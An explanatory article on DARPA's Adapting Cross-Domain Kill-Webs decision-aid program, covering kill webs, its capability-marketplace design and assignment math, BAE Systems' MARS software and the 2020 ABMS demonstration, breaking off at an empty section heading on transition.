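# DARPA's Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK) program

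## What ACK was asked to do and how it began

Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK) is a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which develops new technology for the US military. DARPA's Strategic Technology Office opened the program to proposals in July 2018. ACK's product is decision-aid software that generates and compares options for mission commanders, who make the choice themselves. According to DARPA's *ACK* program page, the software helps a commander select sensors, effectors and support elements from any military service across six domains (space, air, land, surface, subsurface and cyber). An effector is anything that produces the wanted effect on a target, such as a missile, a jammer or a cyber tool. The commander may give a unit a job (tasking) or give a new job to a unit that already has one (retasking). Retasking needs more care because someone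 else has already made plans for that unit.

### From kill chain to kill web

A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to acting on it and checking the result. For example, if a cruise missile is flying toward an air base, a radar detects it, and operators in a command post identify and track it. An officer decides to engage and assigns a launcher, which fires an interceptor. The radar crew then checks whether the missile is still flying. Air & Space Forces Magazine similarly defines the kill chain of conventional warfare as observe, orient, decide and act.

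In the simplest arrangement, the radar, command post and launcher all belong to one battery and work only with each other. If the enemy jams the radar or the launcher runs out of interceptors, the battery cannot intercept its target, even when a Navy destroyer offshore has a working radar and an Air Force fighter nearby has spare missiles.

A kill web is a set of possible kill chains built from interchangeable parts. If the destroyer's radar can send data to the command post and the fighter can fire, the commander can still get from detection to interception. A federal solicitation listed in SAM Daily (2023) defines a kill web as a "composable ensemble of warfighting elements" that can execute several independent kill chains, with particular elements mapped to particular functions.

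If any of ten sensors can work with any of five command posts and any of eight effectors, they can form 10 × 5 × 8 = 400 possible chains. Losing one sensor removes 40 of them and leaves 360. In fixed sets, the same equipment would form at most five complete chains, and losing one set's sensor would also take its command post and effector out of the fight. Real numbers would be lower, since many combinations would be out of range or unable to exchange data. But the options still multiply as units join, which improves resilience but makes it harder to choose among them.

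The Navy had already built a system partway between the two for air defense. Its Naval Integrated Fire Control–Counter Air project links existing systems so that they can engage targets at longer range and more often. *Distributed Kill Chains* (O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons, 2021), a RAND Corporation study for DARPA, classes the project as a "distributed kill chain". Engineers integrated the parts by hand, and the result is static, slow to build and difficult to operate and scale. A web requires being able to swap the parts of a chain as well as draw them from different platforms.

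### Borrowing a unit without the software

Without a tool like ACK, a commander who wants another service's asset requests it through a liaison officer whom that service has posted to the commander's headquarters. The liaison officer finds out what the other service has nearby and passes the request to the headquarters that controls it. Staff there check the request against their existing plan, and a commander with authority over the asset agrees or refuses. After a refusal, the search starts again. This process works much better when the asset is needed next week than when a missile is already in the air.

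Planning is also divided, even within the air domain. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), in its entry for an air-planning program, describes command and control of aircraft as highly centralized. Planners handle reconnaissance, strike and the use of the radio spectrum largely independently, in a process that works best when the enemy can do little to interfere. An Army request for air support brings in another headquarters with another plan.

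According to a second DARPA budget justification from March 2019, getting systems to share information in battle takes weeks to months, even on networks designed to interoperate, when joint operations need it done in minutes or less. DARPA wrote both documents to justify spending on replacements, so neither is a neutral account of the old way, and neither gives a measured time for a request between services. The second also concerns data links, not permission. A commander could have a perfect connection to the destroyer and still not know whether its captain was free to help. ACK addresses the delay in getting permission. DARPA had other programs for the links, including STITCHES, a toolchain that generates software connections between systems that were not designed to communicate.

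### Mosaic Warfare

ACK came out of mosaic warfare, a concept that DARPA's Strategic Technology Office made public in August 2017. *Strategic Technology Office Outlines Vision for “Mosaic Warfare”* (2017) describes a concern that the American advantage in satellites, stealth aircraft and precision weapons was at risk. Comparable components were on sale around the world, and commercial electronics advance so quickly that a system that takes decades to develop can be obsolete on delivery. DARPA proposed using cheaper, simpler systems in large numbers and combining them on demand as a conflict unfolds. Tom Burns, then the office's director, spoke of fighting "as a network" to create "effects webs". If an enemy destroyed many of the systems, the rest would still be able to produce the intended effect.

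In *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare* (Magnuson, 2018), Burns compared current weapons to pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, each engineered for one place in one picture, whereas mosaic tiles can go anywhere. He gave a modest example in which a drone or ground robot moves ahead of the main force, spots an enemy tank and sends back the coordinates, and a launcher in the rear fires. Burns conceded that this sounds as if it should already be possible, but the interfaces could not carry that kind of information and the Army had no such vehicles to send forward.

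Burns retired in 2018 and Timothy Grayson took over the office. In a talk reported by Breaking Defense (2019), Grayson said the aim was to put off choosing a force package (the set of units sent on a mission) until "as close as possible to time of need". This part of Mosaic Warfare bears most directly on ACK. A commander would have only minutes to make a choice that planners once made over days, and would have far more options to consider.

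DARPA expected to reach Mosaic Warfare in stages. O'Donoughue and colleagues reproduce a scheme from a briefing that Grayson gave on 27 July 2018, one week after the ACK solicitation appeared. Its four stages are the distributed kill chain, a "system of systems" that engineers prepare for several battle configurations, an "adaptive kill web", and Mosaic Warfare. In the third stage, commanders select a predefined web before the mission with partly automated help, while in the fourth they compose new webs during the campaign. The scheme gives no example program for either of these two stages. ACK uses the vocabulary of the third, but its stated goal includes retasking units during a mission, which goes beyond selecting a predefined web beforehand.

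The scheme lists only one limit for Mosaic Warfare, which is how much human decision-makers can handle. O’Donoughue and colleagues raise a related worry of their own, based on a comparison with the human immune system. They suggest that such a force might be resilient but inefficient, and that its many cheap systems could overwhelm a centralized command. A biological analogy is weak evidence about military headquarters, but the problem it describes is the one a decision aid is supposed to ease.

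ACK was a DARPA program, separate from two military efforts often mentioned in accounts of it. Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services, which Federal News Network describes as building an "internet of military things". The Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS) is the Air Force's part of JADC2. Grayson said in June 2020 that the ACK program was working closely with ABMS, and the Air Force used ACK software in an ABMS demonstration later that summer.

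### The three obstacles

DARPA names three difficulties that ACK had to overcome. The first is that, during a mission, commanders have "little or no insight" into what other domains have available, how much of it there is, or how well it would work. The officer defending the air base, for example, may know that a destroyer is offshore but not whether it has interceptors left or could fire in the next three minutes.

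The second obstacle is comparing the value of different uses of a resource. Each domain has its own authorities and missions, so it is hard to weigh an outside request against the work a unit is already doing. Suppose the destroyer has four interceptors and orders to protect an aircraft carrier. One of those interceptors may be worth almost anything to the air base's commander, but its worth to the destroyer's captain depends on what might attack the carrier an hour from now, and the two officers have no common scale for comparing these values. This looks like the deepest of the three problems because better information would not remove it. Two commanders with identical information can still disagree about whose need comes first, and each can be right given their own mission.

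The third is comparison. Someone has to rank a commander's possible kill webs fast enough for the ranking to be useful. DARPA's page puts "best" in quotation marks when it describes selecting the best option, which is reasonable because one option may be quicker, another may be more likely to succeed, and a third may leave fewer other missions undone. Grayson publicly set a lower standard, which is probably the right one when a missile is on its way. C4ISRNET's *A weapon system raises its hand if available under DARPA program* (2020) reports that the tool was to identify a "good enough" capability for the tactical level.

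DARPA's approach to all three was to adapt software from e-commerce, so that units needing support and units able to give it could exchange requests and offers in a kind of marketplace. An aircraft that accepts a job still needs a route, perhaps through crowded or foreign airspace. Grayson placed finding that route outside ACK's scope, and C4ISRNET reports that ACK deliberately left it to another DARPA program, ASTARTE.

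### The solicitation and the people who ran the program

The first public hint of ACK came on 10 May 2018, when Craig Lawrence, a program manager in DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, told a conference that the agency was preparing to start a project that summer on battle management across domains. Pomerleau (2018), in *DARPA readying multidomain project*, reports that Lawrence could give few details because the project still needed a final signature, but that it would help develop "kill webs" across all five domains of battle. Lawrence wanted to be able to "discover capability in any domain that exists", either in advance or in real time, without a single central planner. The article does not name ACK, but the subject, office and timing all match, so it seems safe to conclude that this was the project he described.

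Ten weeks later, DARPA published the solicitation as HR001118S0043. HigherGov's *Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-webs (ACK)* (2018), a federal contracts database entry, gives the posting date as 20 July 2018 and the deadline for proposals as 28 September 2018. The competition was full and open, and DARPA was still publishing answers to bidders' questions in mid-September. The deadline fell three days before the federal government's 2019 fiscal year began, and BAE Systems did not receive its contract for ACK software until December 2019. Accounts that date the program to 2019 are therefore using the date of the work rather than that of the solicitation.

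The work had at least two phases. Seapower's *DARPA Selects BAE Systems to Advance Autonomy Software for Multi-Domain Mission Planning* reports a Phase 2 award that followed a Phase 1 demonstration. DARPA's program page does not list any phases or technical areas.

DARPA's *Creating Cross-Domain Kill Webs in Real Time* (2020) names Air Force Colonel Dan Javorsek as ACK's program manager in September 2020. Lawrence was probably the manager at the start, but this is an inference from his preview of the program at the 2018 conference.

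ACK was one of several kill-web efforts at DARPA. The agency's March 2019 budget justification also describes Assault Breaker II, which was to move the military away from service-specific forces "executing prescribed kill chains" and toward a kill web that draws on every domain. Assault Breaker II had $10 million for fiscal 2019, and DARPA requested $18 million for 2020. The plans for those years were to conduct studies, design a secure simulation environment and prepare for experiments, in order to advise the services on what to develop and buy. ACK, by contrast, was meant to give a commander software to use during a fight.

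### What DARPA said the software would do

DARPA's program page describes several benefits the agency expects from ACK, and qualifies the larger claims with "if the program is successful". The first is to use idle capacity in existing forces by pairing the right sensor with the right weapon, even when they belong to different services. DARPA expected this to make the force more lethal without new equipment and to spread the work more evenly across domains. A major war may leave little idle capacity for the marketplace to offer, however, because units tend to be busiest when others need them.

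The second aim was for the software to help the commander quickly replace a lost unit in the chain, which is the resilience the kill web was supposed to provide. The replacement must be both able and free to help, so substitution depends on overcoming the first two obstacles.

DARPA also hoped to protect sensitive capabilities by letting a unit offer an effect without revealing how it would deliver it. For example, the owner of a secret jammer could offer to blind a radar for ten minutes, and the commander who accepted would never learn what had done it. Owners who would otherwise keep their units out of the web might then include them. This secrecy also makes the third obstacle harder, because the commander has to compare an offer with others while knowing less about how it might fail.

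## How a request becomes a kill web, step by step

ACK treats borrowing another service's unit as supply and demand. DARPA calls the commander who needs an effect a consumer, the unit that can provide it a supplier, and the exchange between them the Capability Marketplace. A consumer asks for an effect, suppliers reply with offers, and software combines and ranks those offers. The commander then picks an option, orders go out, and the software revises the plan if something fails. DARPA's program page names the parts of this marketplace but doesn't give the whole sequence. The program it describes was still comparing several technical approaches, so the details probably varied between them.

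### Asking for an effect

Suppose a cruise missile is heading for an air base. Under the old method, the base's commander might ask for an interceptor from a particular destroyer. In the marketplace, the commander would ask for someone to stop the missile within four minutes, at least 30 kilometers from the base. Because the request doesn't specify the means, a fighter patrol, a ground battery or a ship could answer it. The request also needs some measure of importance so that the software can weigh it against others.

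A loosely worded request attracts offers that don't meet the commander's need. For example, a unit might offer to jam the missile's guidance when the commander needs it destroyed, because a jammed missile could still fall on a nearby town. If the wording is too tight, only one unit can answer and the commander is back to the old method.

When DARPA wrote its page on ACK, it was still investigating "the right bid and offer language" for consumers and suppliers. That language determines which exchanges are possible. If a fighter squadron can help only when a tanker is available, and the language cannot express that condition, the squadron must either make a promise it may not be able to keep or stay out of the market.

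### Replying with an offer

Each supplier deals with the marketplace through a Virtual Liaison, which DARPA describes as a "service abstraction". In software, an abstraction hides a system's inner workings behind a common interface. A squadron and a submarine could therefore make offers in the same form without sharing their plans.

The supplier's side would check fuel, weapons and existing tasks before replying. This fits the decentralized search that Lawrence described in 2018. Units would not have to constantly report their condition to one central computer, whose loss would stop the market. But if a liaison's information is wrong, its offers may be too. For example, a Virtual Liaison that last received data from its squadron ten minutes ago may offer fighters that no longer have the fuel.

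Grayson gave a simpler account in June 2020, reported by C4ISRNET. He said an available asset "raises its hand" in the system, which uses online-auction technology to find assets that can take on extra work. He said of an aircraft offered for an Army problem, "How you get there, how you're going to do it, don't care." Leaving out those details keeps messages short and suits his "good enough" standard. But a patrol with an 80 percent chance of success and one with a 30 percent chance could both be offered.

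For the software to rank offers, each one therefore has to include the effect, when the supplier can deliver it, the chance of success, and what other work the supplier would have to give up. It also has to include any conditions, such as a radar track from another unit, and an expiry time. Public descriptions support some of this list. DARPA's page mentions capacity and quality of service, and Grayson said an asset could report how much bandwidth it had available for the immediate need. The rest follows from what any ranking would require.

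An offer from the owner of a secret jammer would give these figures and leave out the aircraft and the technique. But if suppliers hide their methods, the commander may not see that two of them depend on the same thing. Suppose two suppliers each offer a 0.7 chance of stopping the same missile. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91. If both depend on the same satellite link, and that link is the only thing likely to fail, the chance is still 0.7 and the second supplier adds no protection. Software with access to both suppliers' secrets could detect the shared link, but it would also gather those secrets in one place.

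Offers can leak information too. Someone who requested jamming against one radar after another could work out the jammer's range from which requests drew an offer. To hide that range, the jammer's owner might have to turn down some jobs it could do.

### Ranking the combinations

Few suppliers can complete a kill chain alone. With 20 sensors, 10 data relays and 15 effectors, there are 20 × 10 × 15 = 3,000 possible chains for one target. For five targets, there are 3,000⁵, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ combinations. Excluding those that use the same unit twice still leaves about 2 × 10¹⁶. A computer checking a billion per second would need nearly eight months to get through them all. The software therefore has to discard hopeless pairings early and find good combinations without listing every one.

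A general way to state the problem, which DARPA does not attribute to ACK, is to choose the assignments that maximize the sum of

(request value × chance of success − supplier's cost)

while using each asset at most once. In the simplest version, each request also receives at most one asset. In the following invented example, there are two requests and two assets, and each cell gives the net value of one pairing.

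| | Request A, worth 100 | Request B, worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighter patrol, cost 15 | 100 × 0.8 − 15 = 65 | 60 × 0.7 − 15 = 27 |
| Ground battery, cost 10 | 100 × 0.7 − 10 = 60 | 60 × 0.1 − 10 = −4 |

If the software serves A first, it picks the fighters, which have the highest net value there. Only the battery is left for B, and its net value there is negative, so B goes unserved and the total is 65. If the software considers both requests together, it gives the battery to A and the fighters to B, for a total of 60 + 27 = 87. Serving A first misses this plan because it doesn't take into account that the battery is almost as good as the fighters against A but nearly useless against B.

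The result also depends on the prices the suppliers report. The fighters' expected contribution to B is 60 × 0.7 = 42. If the air supplier prices them above that, B goes unserved and the total falls to 60.

Computers can solve even large tables like this exactly and quickly. The problem becomes much harder when a chain needs several assets at once, or when several weapons may fire at one target. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) studies the second case, known as weapon-target assignment. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every large case. The paper's formula minimizes the expected value of the surviving targets plus the cost of the weapons used. If both assets in the example engage A, the target survives with a chance of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the expected gain is 94, or 69 after costs. Simple auctions treat bids as independent,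 so they would add 80 and 70 to get 150, which is more than the target is worth.

In Mammadov and colleagues' method, each unit bids according to what its weapon would add to the current assignment. Units exchange bids with their neighbors, settle conflicts and repeat the process. With both assets on A, the fighters add only 9 after costs, but they would add 27 on B. Moving them raises the total from 69 to 87 without a central planner. In simulations, the method produced better assignments than two earlier algorithms and used less communication. Mammadov and colleagues wanted to limit communication partly because an enemy can locate units by their transmissions.

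DARPA was assessing how much processing and bandwidth the ACK marketplace would need, and how its performance would depend on the numbers of consumers, suppliers and constraints. For example, if 200 suppliers each answer 50 requests, they send 10,000 offers. At one kilobyte each, the offers total 10 megabytes, which would take more than 13 minutes to send over a shared radio link carrying 100 kilobits per second. Shorter offers would take less time to send, but they would leave out the conditions and probabilities that make a ranking useful.

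DARPA also listed the planning horizon, which is how far ahead the software plans. Sending an idle fighter patrol may use little more than fuel over the next ten minutes, but that patrol may be the only defense against a second raid within three hours. With a short horizon, the software undervalues assets and uses them up early, while a long horizon relies on forecasts of what the enemy will do and multiplies the combinations again.

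### Selection and orders

The commander then chooses from the ranked options. DARPA reports that in the Air Force's 2020 demonstration, the software analyzed thousands of options and recommended both the assets and a command-and-control "play", apparently a set of coordinated actions, as in sports.

Lisa Sanders, director of science and technology at US Special Operations Command, said at the same event as Grayson that ACK could help operators reach decisions "their brain wouldn't have come up with on its own", according to C4ISRNET. But a commander who would never have thought of an option may also be poorly placed to judge it. A single score makes it even harder to judge, because a total of 87 looks the same whether the probabilities behind it came from test firings or from a guess.

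Two commanders may also accept the same fighters within seconds of each other. Online shops handle this by holding an item for a few minutes while the customer pays. A military marketplace could do the same, but then no one else could use the fighters while one commander decided.

A liaison officer gets the owner's consent after a request arrives, but Grayson's version ("You said you can do it, go execute that mission") seems to require consent before the asset is offered. The squadron's commander would have to set limits in advance, such as allowing the Virtual Liaison to lend two of four fighters until 15:00. Much of the promised speed depends on this, because the old delay would return if the owner reviewed every match. DARPA's program page does not explain how owners would set the limits.

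Once a play is selected, ACK sends instructions to other systems. In the demonstration, the play went to an incident-management application and to a fire-control system, which used automated messages to scramble fighters. This step can fail halfway, for example if the fighters receive their orders but the radar crew that should guide them receives none. Waiting for every unit to confirm before any of them moves would prevent this but delay the response by some seconds.

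### Revising the plan

Once units are moving, the software has to detect when the plan no longer fits the situation. BAE Systems' software for ACK reads incoming data to track planned tasks and generates options for adding new ones. Seapower reports that the software can add tasks against new targets to a plan of hundreds of missions in fractions of a second per target. That figure doesn't measure the quality of the new plan. Adding targets one at a time can produce the mistake in the example, where serving A first lost 22 points, unless the software also re-evaluates the tasks it has already assigned.

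Suppose the ground battery breaks down before it fires, while the fighters are on their way to B. Leaving them on that course yields 27 and sending them to A yields 65, so A is the better choice under the formula. But redirecting them takes away support that another unit had promised to the commander who made request B. Turning around also takes time, and the move stops being worthwhile if the fighters' chance of success against A has dropped below 0.42. Software that ignored such losses could keep units turning back and forth as the estimates changed. In the program's second phase, BAE Systems was to work on rapidly assessing the benefits and drawbacks of using assets when adapting missions.

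### What a military market lacks

DARPA had previously funded a University of Michigan project on markets without central control. *Survivability through Market-Based Adaptivity*, by Eggleston, Jamin and colleagues, describes that project, although no stated link connects it to ACK. Military units do not spend their own money, set prices in a shared currency, or profit from a sale, as buyers and sellers in an online auction do. The research on how to replace these features is general theory and does not describe ACK's own algorithms.

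With no money at stake, a commander loses nothing by exaggerating. Suppose only the fighters are left in the example. They should go to A, for a net value of 65. If B's commander claims that the request is worth 120 instead of 60, its net value appears to be 120 × 0.7 − 15 = 69, and the fighters go to B, where their true net value is 27. Even if both requests are honest, the supplier can keep its fighters at home by stating a cost of 81 instead of 15, since their expected contribution is at most 80. Neither officer needs to be dishonest. A squadron commander whose job is to protect one sector will naturally assign a high cost to leaving it. The method of Mammadov and colleagues does not address this, since it assumes that all units share the same target values and cooperate.

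One response is to issue artificial money. *Resource Allocation and Conversion along the Org Chart* (Deng, Fikioris and colleagues, 2026) studies markets inside organizations, including one at Google where teams use credits to buy time on AI chips. Credits have no value outside the market and serve only to express priorities. For example, suppose three commands have 50, 30 and 20 credits, and each wants as much as it can get of 10 hours of drone surveillance. At 10 credits per hour, they buy 5, 3 and 2 hours, which uses all 10. Handing out those shares directly has two drawbacks, as Deng and colleagues point out. A team's share of something it cannot use goes to waste, and every change in supply or demand requires a new calculation.

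Their model fits a military hierarchy in one respect, because it lets each branch keep some resources for itself and use those before buying from outside. Credits also discourage exaggeration if a commander who spends them on one missile has fewer left for the next. However, a joint commander would still have to set the budgets, deciding in advance whose missions matter more, and those budgets could be wrong within hours. The market therefore leaves the disagreement over value to someone with the authority to settle it, which may be the most that any software can do. Interceptors are also harder to share than chip time because they can't be divided.

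Credits alone give suppliers no reason to report their costs truthfully. *Decentralized Combinatorial Auctions for Multi-Unit Resource Allocation* (Yen and Sun, 2018) discusses the best-known remedy, the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which charges each winning bidder for the loss it causes the others. The equivalent rule for suppliers pays each one its reported cost plus whatever it adds to the total. In the example, the total is 87 with the fighters and 60 without them, so the air supplier receives 15 + 27 = 42. If it had reported a cost of 30, the total would have been 72 and the payment 30 + 12, also 42. The supplier gains nothing by overstating its cost, and it loses the job if it reports more than 42. This assumes that a squadron wants the credits, perhaps because it could spend them on tanker support the next day.

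The mechanism also requires finding the best possible allocation, which Yen and Sun call computationally infeasible when bidders want combinations of items. A method that takes less computation ranks the bids with a simple formula, grants them in order, and charges each winner the lowest bid that would still have won. If the bids are sealed and the formula is suitable, bidders still do best by bidding honestly. Yen and Sun then removed the central auctioneer, which would appeal to a force that expects to lose its command posts. In their simulations, the decentralized auction chose the same winners as the centralized one, with lower total bids and payments. But it no longer guaranteed honest bidding, because bidders could see their rivals' bids and change their own. ACK's aim of decentralized adaptation would conflict with honest bidding in the same way if its suppliers could see one another's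 offers.

### What kind of AI this is

ACK is artificial intelligence in the sense of automated planning and optimization, in which software searches through possible plans and scores them. Its algorithms come from e-commerce. C4ISRNET applies the term "artificial intelligence" only to ASTARTE, the route-planning program, and Seapower calls BAE Systems' product autonomy software. Neither Seapower nor DARPA's program page mentions machine learning. A developer could train a model on past exercises to estimate the chances of success used in the ranking, but none of these accounts documents such a model in ACK.

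## What was built and what the tests showed

### MARS and its builders

The only ACK software known by name is the Multi-domain Adaptive Request Service (MARS). FAST Labs, BAE Systems' research division, created it in the program's first phase with Carnegie Mellon University and Uncharted Software, a data-visualization company. BAE Systems credits all three but does not say who made which part. DARPA then gave BAE Systems a $6.5 million Phase 2 contract to develop the software further.

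That award almost certainly dates from 31 August 2021, which puts the start of Phase 2 about 20 months after BAE Systems' ACK contract of December 2019. The company's website dates the award announcement 31 August 2020, the first day of the ABMS demonstration (BAE Systems, 2020), but the announcement's reference number is 095/2021, and Seapower (2021) published it on 31 August 2021.

No other company has a confirmed ACK contract. HigherGov's entry for the solicitation lists no winners, and DARPA's account of the ABMS demonstration attributes the decision software to the program without naming a company. Other teams may well have taken part, since DARPA describes weighing "different technical approaches" against each other, although one team could also have tried several.

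The program's total cost is unknown too. DARPA's March 2019 budget documents *Network-Centric Warfare Technology*, *Command, Control and Communications Systems* and *Sensor Technology* do not mention ACK by name, though one might expect them to. Other programs account for all the money requested for their unclassified projects in fiscal 2020, the year BAE Systems received its ACK contract. ACK's funding may have come from another DARPA account, an earlier year's money or the classified projects in these accounts. The Phase 2 contract was small by DARPA's standards. SoSITE, the DARPA program that produced STITCHES, had a budget nearly four times as large, $24.6 million, for fiscal 2019 alone.

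### The Phase 1 demonstration

The Phase 1 demonstration took place during a live exercise, in which MARS tracked the planned tasks and generated options for adding new ones.

Tracking matters because a plan goes out of date as soon as units start to carry it out. For example, a feed might report that a tanker due to refuel two fighters at 14:00 is running 20 minutes late. Software that worked from the original plan would offer those fighters for a new task at 14:05, while they were still waiting for fuel. If it tracked the tanker, it would offer them later or look for another pair.

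The only performance figure that BAE Systems published is fractions of a second for each added target. At half a second per target, adding six incoming missiles would take three seconds, less time than a commander would need to read the options, so computing speed would no longer be the bottleneck. But the company did not identify the exercise or report how many targets MARS added. It also did not claim that any unit acted on an option, so MARS may have run alongside the exercise without directing any part of it.

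The exercise may have been the ABMS demonstration, since the timing fits, but neither DARPA nor BAE Systems connects the two. Their accounts also describe different jobs. MARS fitted new tasks into a large plan, while the ABMS commander needed a defense against a few missiles. It is safer not to treat the results of one as evidence for the other.

In Phase 2, BAE Systems was to scale up the software and have it automatically identify available assets across domains. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems continues ACK work* reports that the program would end with a full-scale demonstration in an operationally realistic setting. DARPA's program page does not describe one. It also gives no results from the agency's study of bandwidth, marketplace size and planning horizon. Those results would show how large a force the software could serve.

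### The ABMS demonstration

DARPA has described ACK being used in one test, the second of the Air Force's ABMS "onramps", which are field trials where military units and companies connect their systems to see what works. DARPA gives the dates as 31 August to 4 September 2020, while Pope, in *Advanced Battle Management System field test brings Joint Force together across all*, gives 3 September as the last day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Smart’ Bullet Downs Cruise Missile in 2nd ABMS Test* (2020) reports that the test involved more than 1,600 personnel and 60 companies, at four test ranges and a command center at Joint Base Andrews in Maryland.

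According to Breaking Defense's *ABMS Demo Proves AI Chops For C2* (2020), the organizers scripted a crisis with Russia that escalated through cyberattacks and the jamming of American satellites until six cruise missiles were heading for the United States.

ACK's part began when an air commander had to quickly choose a response to incoming aerial threats. According to DARPA, once the commander selected the "play" that the software recommended, ACK sent it to the Air Force's Command and Control Incident Management Emergency Response Application (C2IMERA) and to the Composite Tracker and Classifier, a ground-based fire-control system. Automated messages then went out over Link 16, a radio data link that American and allied forces already use, to scramble fighters and intercept the missiles.

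DARPA reports that ACK analyzed "thousands of options," which is not many for a computer. The 45 units in the earlier example already form 3,000 chains against one target, and a computer can score that many in well under a second. The problem is much harder when several targets require the same units, but DARPA's figure doesn't show whether ACK had to handle that.

STITCHES carried the messages between machines by generating middleware, software that translates what one system sends into what another can use. For example, if a radar reports altitude in feet and a fire-control computer expects meters, the generated code converts the number on the way. Neither system needs new hardware or changes to its own software, and the two do not have to adopt a common standard. *STITCHES SoS Technology Integration Tool Chain for Heterogeneous Electronic Systems* (Fortunato, 2016) described the tool two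 years before the ACK solicitation.

The demonstration is probably better evidence for STITCHES than for ACK. A link mostly works if messages arrive in a usable form. But a poor recommendation can still lead to an intercept. For example, it might use up the only fighters that could have met a second raid.

DARPA's staff also got ACK, STITCHES and other ABMS software accredited and running on a secure network within days. Security approval can delay military software even when the code works.

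### Live shots and simulated ones

Six BQM-167 target drones represented the cruise missiles over White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and several crews fired real weapons at them. *ABMS Onramp 2 sees second MQ-9 AIM-9X shot and other CMD tactics* (Bray, 2020) describes two of the firings for the Air Force wing that carried them out. *MQ-9 Reaper, Howitzer, Rocket Toting F-16 All Shoot Down Mock Cruise Missiles* (The War Zone, 2020) and *Air Force Intercepts Missile with Hypervelocity Projectile* (Dahlgren) cover others, and the accounts do not fully agree.

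| Weapon | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Hypervelocity projectile from an Army howitzer | Shot down a drone |
| Hypervelocity projectile from a Navy deck gun | Dahlgren credits Army and Navy artillery with the kill; the Air Force kept the Navy gun's result private |
| AIM-9X missile from an MQ-9 drone | The War Zone reports a kill; Bray reports that the crew "successfully employed" the missile |
| AGR-20A guided rocket from an F-16 | The War Zone reports a kill; Bray reports a live-fire test and sensor limitations still to solve |
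| AIM-9X missile from a ground launcher | Fired, with no result made public |

None of these accounts connects ACK to a particular shot. Bray credits the wider network with sending target data to the MQ-9's crew and does not mention ACK. The fighters in DARPA's account may have been the aircraft that Air & Space Forces Magazine said scrambled in Florida. If so, they were too far away to shoot down drones in New Mexico, and their intercept must have been simulated. A Northern Command description by Baker, Chapman and colleagues (2020) also suggests a simulated intercept, since it lists the "simulated kill" of cruise missiles among the aims of the demonstrations. The evidence is circumstantial, but it is good reason not to credit ACK with the howitzer's much-publicized hit.

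That week, General Glen VanHerck, the head of Northern Command, told reporters of the AI tools, "I am not a skeptic after watching today." Will Roper, the Air Force's acquisition chief, thought the tools that generate courses of action needed more work and said he "would not give it the check box", even though VanHerck and other commands would gladly have taken them as they were. It is unclear whether either comment applies to ACK, because several programs, including the Pentagon's Project Maven, were generating courses of action, and neither official is quoted naming DARPA's software. Roper was also talking about tools that use machine learning, and ACK is not known to use it.

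### How to judge a test like this

A fair test would give two groups of staff the same attack, one using ACK and the other using phones and chat, without showing either group the script. The nearest thing to a published baseline is the 12-minute "telephone game" that Northern Command officials described to Breaking Defense, in which staff watching separate screens call one another until a colonel has enough information to decide whether the threat is real. Roper said the demonstration's kill chain took "seconds, not minutes".

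These two figures measure different things. The 12 minutes describe routine work by people who don't know whether an attack is under way, while Roper's seconds come from a scripted event. Faster data sharing could also account for the whole improvement, even without a decision aid. Isolating ACK's contribution would require a third group that had the shared data but not the recommendations.

Decision time should be measured from the first detection to the order, including the time the commander spends reading and questioning the options. DARPA did not publish that time for ACK, and the MARS figure covers only the computing time.

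The quality of the choice is harder to measure, because a hit depends largely on the weapon. In the earlier example with two requests, a tool that found the 65-point plan would have looked as successful on the day as one that found the 87-point plan, as long as the fighters hit their target. Analysts would have to work out the best available plan afterwards and compare the recommendation with it. The rate at which commanders rejected the software's first suggestion would also help, although a commander who accepts every suggestion may have good reason to trust the tool or may have no time to check it. DARPA published nothing on either measure.

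Some information about lost links is available, but it concerns the network as a whole. Connections between the four ranges kept failing, partly because of the weather, and Roper called this "something we fought with all day". In a practice run on 1 September, the volume of data delayed some feeds by up to five minutes before programmers fixed the problem. A cruise missile flying at 800 kilometers per hour covers about 67 kilometers in five minutes, so a plan based on such a feed could send fighters to the wrong place. It is not public whether ACK used the delayed feeds or would have recognized them as old. No account of the week describes a trial in which someone deliberately gave ACK false tracks or offers, as an enemy would try to do.

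One event would be too little evidence in any case. If a system succeeds six times out of six, its true failure rate could still be as high as 39 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Ruling out a failure rate above 5 percent at the same confidence level takes 59 independent successes in a row. A demonstration on test ranges, with real drones and more than a thousand people, is too expensive to repeat that often, so most of the evidence would have to come from simulation.

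Seven months later, DARPA's deputy director, Peter Highnam, described the demonstration to a Senate subcommittee. In *Defense Innovation and Research* (Highnam, 2021), he repeated that ACK played "a critical role" and analyzed thousands of options, but he gave no times, success rates or comparisons.

### Wargames and related programs

Wargames can be repeated more often and cost less. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense think tank, examined Mosaic Warfare in wargames in 2020. Such games can help show whether commanders would benefit from a force they can recombine quickly. But unless the players use ACK itself, the organizers have to assume how well such software performs, so the games don't test its performance.

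DARPA had planned more rigorous comparisons for related programs. Its 2019 budget documents describe PROTEUS, which was developing tools that let small units assemble their own forces for urban combat. DARPA planned to run a scenario in a virtual testbed and compare the outcome with a benchmark from a Marine Corps exercise. Another program, SESU, was to develop adaptive kill webs for small units facing a much larger enemy, and to use virtual wargames to develop ways to measure their performance. These plans were for different software, so even good results would be only indirect evidence for ACK. But they show that DARPA considered a baseline practical for this kind of tool, so it is less likely that ACK has no published baseline because one was too difficult to produce. Secrecy is another possible explanation, since a list of the conditions under which ACK chose badly would be useful to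 an enemy.

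## What came after: JAWS, the services and JADC2

DARPA builds and demonstrates new technology, but it does not maintain software for the armed forces long term. Another organization had to take over ACK before commanders could rely on it, a step the Pentagon calls transition. In its 2019 budget documents, DARPA wrote that many programs "will transition to the Services", often before anyone had built a prototype.

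### What a transition requires

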